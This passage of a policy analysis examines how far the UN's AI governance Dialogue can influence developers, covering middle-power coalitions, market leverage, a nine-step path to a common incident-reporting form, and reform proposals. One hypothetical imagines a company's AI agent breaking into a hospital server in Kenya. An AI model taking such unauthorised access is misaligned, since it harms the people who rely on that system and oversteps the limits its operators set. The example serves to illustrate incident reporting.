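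The comparison leaves out that airlines obey aviation rules partly because countries can refuse to let their aircraft land. States also backed those rules with a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944. A company can offer an AI model over the internet from a data centre on another continent, and if it publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy them. Governments would have to pass and enforce their own laws before a UN baseline had similar force.

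The United States has rejected the UN process, and no other government has visibly punished it. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against the Panel's members. The EU, which had praised the list of members, joined the American-led Pax Silica four months later.

Texts that need the agreement of nearly all states also tend to be weak. Joris de Mooij, in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), argues that the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum everyone will accept. The Geneva meeting fits this argument, since governments had put capacity-building first in the consultation and the areas of convergence published by the UN Innovation Network contain no safety test for frontier models.

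Some governments also suspect that safety rules would keep them behind. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that at the General Assembly in September, Pakistan supported calls to slow frontier AI but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The fear is reasonable for a country that has no frontier developer and might want one.

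The best answer is to negotiate safety and capacity together. In January, NYU CIC proposed a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" that would pair a common framework for evaluating frontier models with wider access to computing power, data and skills. A new testing laboratory in Nairobi, for example, would train Kenyan specialists and could test whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili. But richer countries would have to pay for much of this. At India's AI summit in February, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the UN's proposed fund, to which no government is obliged to contribute.

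Some governments are willing to go further on safety than the Geneva text. In September, 21 countries, including the Netherlands, called for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI systems (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China joined them. Twenty-one willing governments can probably agree on a demanding text more easily than 193 can.

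### Coalitions of middle powers

Former British foreign secretary William Hague (2026) quotes Canadian prime minister Mark Carney on the need for "building coalitions that work", one issue at a time. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve a real choice of technology.

The UN forum could help such countries find partners. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that some could pool computing power and others could work with researchers and companies on standards for watermarking or detecting deepfakes. It accepts that the Dialogue cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China.

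In theory, a coalition could also use its control over chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. But these machines contain American parts, which gives Washington influence over where ASML can sell them. The Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, in June, three months before the call for stronger oversight, so it is unlikely to use the machines against the United States.

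Gideon Rachman doubts that the middle powers have much strength to pool. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), he argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. ITU figures cited by NYU CIC support his argument. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and more than 150 countries have none.

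Dependence also makes threats less credible, because a government that fears losing a model is in a weak position to threaten to ban it. Participants told Tanner and colleagues that after the US government restricted Fable 5, many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. Some firms are turning to Chinese models or combining them with American ones, which gives them an alternative but makes them depend on Chinese developers too.

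Rival venues weaken coalitions further, because a government can look for the one with the weakest requirements. Companies can similarly look for countries with looser rules. CFG, a European think tank, argues that deployment shifts to less regulated countries as the EU's AI Act takes effect. CFG wants the Dialogue to develop a common audit method, since no other forum includes every country. A common method would make systems easier to compare across borders, but it would not stop companies from moving unless the countries they moved to also required audits.

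### How much market power other countries have

The largest technology companies earn about half their revenue outside the United States. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the share was 51% in 2024, and for Microsoft it was 49% in the year to June 2025. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States.

These figures are a rough guide to market power over AI. Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, and Microsoft also sells office software and cloud services. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, so a free user in Brazil adds to its usage but hardly to its revenue. But a regulator can put more than a company's AI revenue at risk. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover on providers of general-purpose models, so the maximum for Alphabet in 2024 would have been about $10.5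 billion.

Foreign revenue is also unevenly spread. Alphabet earned 29% of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and 16% in Asia-Pacific, but only 6% in Canada and Latin America combined. Even if Costa Rica persuaded all its neighbours to act, little of the company's income would be at risk. A coalition would need the EU and probably several large Asian economies, but the EU already has its own law, so it needs the coalition least.

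Companies can leave a market too. In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal models from the EU, blaming the regulatory environment. A ban would also deprive a country's businesses and users of a product they rely on. Foreign governments therefore have the most leverage when a demand costs the developer much less than leaving would. They could probably get companies to fill in a standard incident form, but would find it much harder to make them delay their best models.

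### Keeping rivals in contact

In a March report, Chatham House (2026) calls global coordination "close to impossible" under AI's current political economy. Because the United States and China put national advantage first, it wants states and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and plan how to cooperate afterwards. This is a reason to expect little from the Dialogue now but still keep it going, because governments would save time after a serious accident if they already had common terms and knew whom to call.

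The United States and China, the two leading powers, have less need of the UN for dealing with AI incidents since they announced their own channel. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much without American and Chinese cooperation on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models. Tony Oweke told Stokel-Walker that any UN role beyond hosting blunt discussions would require convincing the US government, and he called this "an extremely uphill task".

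A UN channel would be more useful to countries other than the United States and China. According to Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned G20 finance officials that many institutions now depend on the same few AI models and cloud providers, so one weakness could spread quickly. If a fault in an American model stopped payments at banks in thirty countries, a channel between the US and Chinese governments would not help those countries' central banks.

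Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants the UN to concentrate on problems that cross borders and leave the rest to national or regional authorities. She suggests that international action might work for detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. A two-day annual meeting is too infrequent for this, so the UN would need a contact point staffed all year.

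### Whether inclusion could excuse inaction

Some critics worry that the Dialogue could become a substitute for action. Aneja and Gupta argue that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of AI's harms, and that the main challenge is acting on the evidence. They also object to treating more access to AI as good in itself without considering who profits from it and whether it works in development projects. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) made a similar point before the Geneva meeting in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*. They wrote that hardly anyone would disagree that AI must benefit humanity, but that building institutions to put this into practice is much harder.

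Companies could also benefit from endless discussion. Oweke says they keep asking governments to work together on AI safety but have "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses it. He expects them to take part more in future, though this would prove little if they only made speeches.

There is no known case of a government postponing a law to wait for the Dialogue, or of a developer citing its attendance there to refuse an audit. Either would be clear evidence of harm.

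In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* (2026), Oweke responds to such criticism by arguing that many developing countries have had bad experiences with rules made in smaller groups. They are now using the UN to seek changes to international tax rules and debt handling, and they want to influence AI rules before they face the same problem. This is a good reason for them to take part, but it does not show that the countries with the most capable AI will listen.

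### From a speech in Geneva to a changed company practice

Costa Rica's proposal for "minimal viable interoperability" by the 2027 Dialogue shows how much has to happen before a UN discussion affects a developer. The proposal includes shared terms, comparable risk classes and compatible incident reports. The incident reports are closest to developers' daily work. A UAE foreign ministry adviser told the same session that when a safety failure happens in one country, regulators elsewhere have no guaranteed way to learn from it.

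If an American company's AI agent broke into a hospital server in Kenya, the proposal would have Kenya describe the incident on a standard form. Regulators in Brazil and Japan would then recognise a fault they had also seen, and the company would restrict its agents' network access. Getting from Kenya's report to that restriction would take at least nine decisions.

| Decision | Who takes it | If the United States abstains |
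|---|---|---|
| 1. Put incident reports on the agenda for 2027 | The Dialogue's Co-Chairs | No effect |
| 2. Draft a form and its definitions | Volunteer governments, perhaps with the OECD | The draft loses official American advice |
| 3. Accept the form as a common understanding | All governments, probably by consensus | It can still pass |
| 4. Support it in the review of the Compact | The General Assembly | It can still pass, but binds nobody |
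| 5. Make reporting compulsory | Parliaments and regulators | No new federal duty, but other laws still apply |
| 6. Pay staff to receive and read the reports | Each government | Other countries' offices can still work |
| 7. Share the reports across borders | Regulators | American agencies may keep theirs |
| 8. Use one reporting procedure in every market | The developer | It may leave out incidents in the United States |
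| 9. Restrict the agents' network access | The developer | Still possible, but with less evidence and pressure |

Nobody has yet taken on the second decision, although much of the material for it exists. The OECD has a system for classifying AI incidents, and New York and California have worked together on a definition. The trade association CCIA wants governments to base their AI rules on voluntary international standards to make the rules compatible. Its members might therefore help with a common form if it saved them from filling in a different one for each country.

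Risk classes will be harder to agree on. The UAE adviser said no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk AI". Okolo and Raji's comparison of African and European texts shows why. The EU's AI Act has four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The African Union's strategy has four types: environmental risks, risks from AI systems such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values. The EU sorts risks by how serious they are and the African Union by what they affect, so nobody can convert one list into the other, but a common form could include both.

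An American abstention would do little damage to the first four decisions. Governments can reach consensus while one of them stays silent, and the Assembly can vote if they fail. An American objection would be worse, because the Co-Chairs would have to weaken the text or give up on consensus. Abstention matters more once regulators start sharing reports. Developers do much of their testing in the United States, and a foreign regulator may never hear of an incident that happens inside a company before a model's release. California's law covers some of these incidents, but the state doesn't have to send its reports to Kenya.

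If each of the nine decisions had an 80% chance of going the right way, and none affected the others, the chance of all nine doing so would be about 13%. That figure is illustrative, because an early success would make later ones more likely and some steps are optional. The EU, Japan and Brazil could adopt a common form without waiting for 193 governments to endorse it, and developers with many customers there might then use it everywhere. Costa Rica's date is realistic for a draft form and perhaps for a common understanding. Most countries would need longer to pass a law, so companies are unlikely to change their practices before 2028.

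### Reforms that need no new mandate

Governments and UN officials could already do several things to make the Dialogue more useful:

- **Test AI products across borders.** Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want a small group of countries to connect their regulatory sandboxes, as financial regulators do through the Global Financial Innovation Network.
- **Separate settled problems from open ones.** Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to distinguish well-documented harms from questions that need more discussion. The Co-Chairs could do this in the agenda and in their next summary.
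- **Work through standards bodies.** Participants at the United Nations Foundation's meeting called technical standards a "hidden power" in AI governance. Governments could send experts to the groups that write them.
- **Hold regular regional meetings.** Aneja and Gupta propose regional hubs with enough money and authority to influence the agenda. Governments could start with voluntary meetings, but would have to find the money.

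Shared purchasing conditions would be the most useful addition to this list. A group of ministries could agree to buy AI systems only from companies that report serious incidents on the common form. The ministries would not need a UN vote, American consent or, in many countries, a new law. The effect on developers would depend on how much they spend.

Chatham House suggests that the UN's digital office could connect these efforts. One speaker in the Brookings discussion compared this role to conducting an orchestra, with the UN coordinating existing institutions instead of writing new frameworks. The office would have to avoid adding more paperwork. Chatham House also warns that a badly managed process could increase fragmentation.

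### Reforms that need new decisions by governments

Other proposals would turn the Dialogue into a different kind of body. Under NYU CIC's roadmap, governments would negotiate annexes on subjects from frontier models to the use of AI in public services. The founding resolution provides for common understandings on priority areas, but an agreement of this size would almost certainly need a new mandate. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye went further in September and called for a UN convention on AI, which would bind only the states that ratified it.

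Aneja and Gupta want compulsory disclosure by frontier developers and enforceable red lines. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want companies to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. The Assembly could recommend these measures, but national governments would have to pass them into law. If the United States and China did not, the rules would apply to most leading developers only in their foreign markets.

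The review of the Compact is the obvious time to propose a stronger mandate. Oweke expects it between October 2027 and August 2028, and says governments could then add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue or begin work on a legal instrument. They could also decide that the two bodies are ineffective and close them. Any state can propose a resolution sooner, but the divided vote on Russia's text in November suggests an early attempt could harden opposition. Supporters of a convention would have a stronger case at the review if several countries were already using a common incident form and could show which failures it had helped them find.
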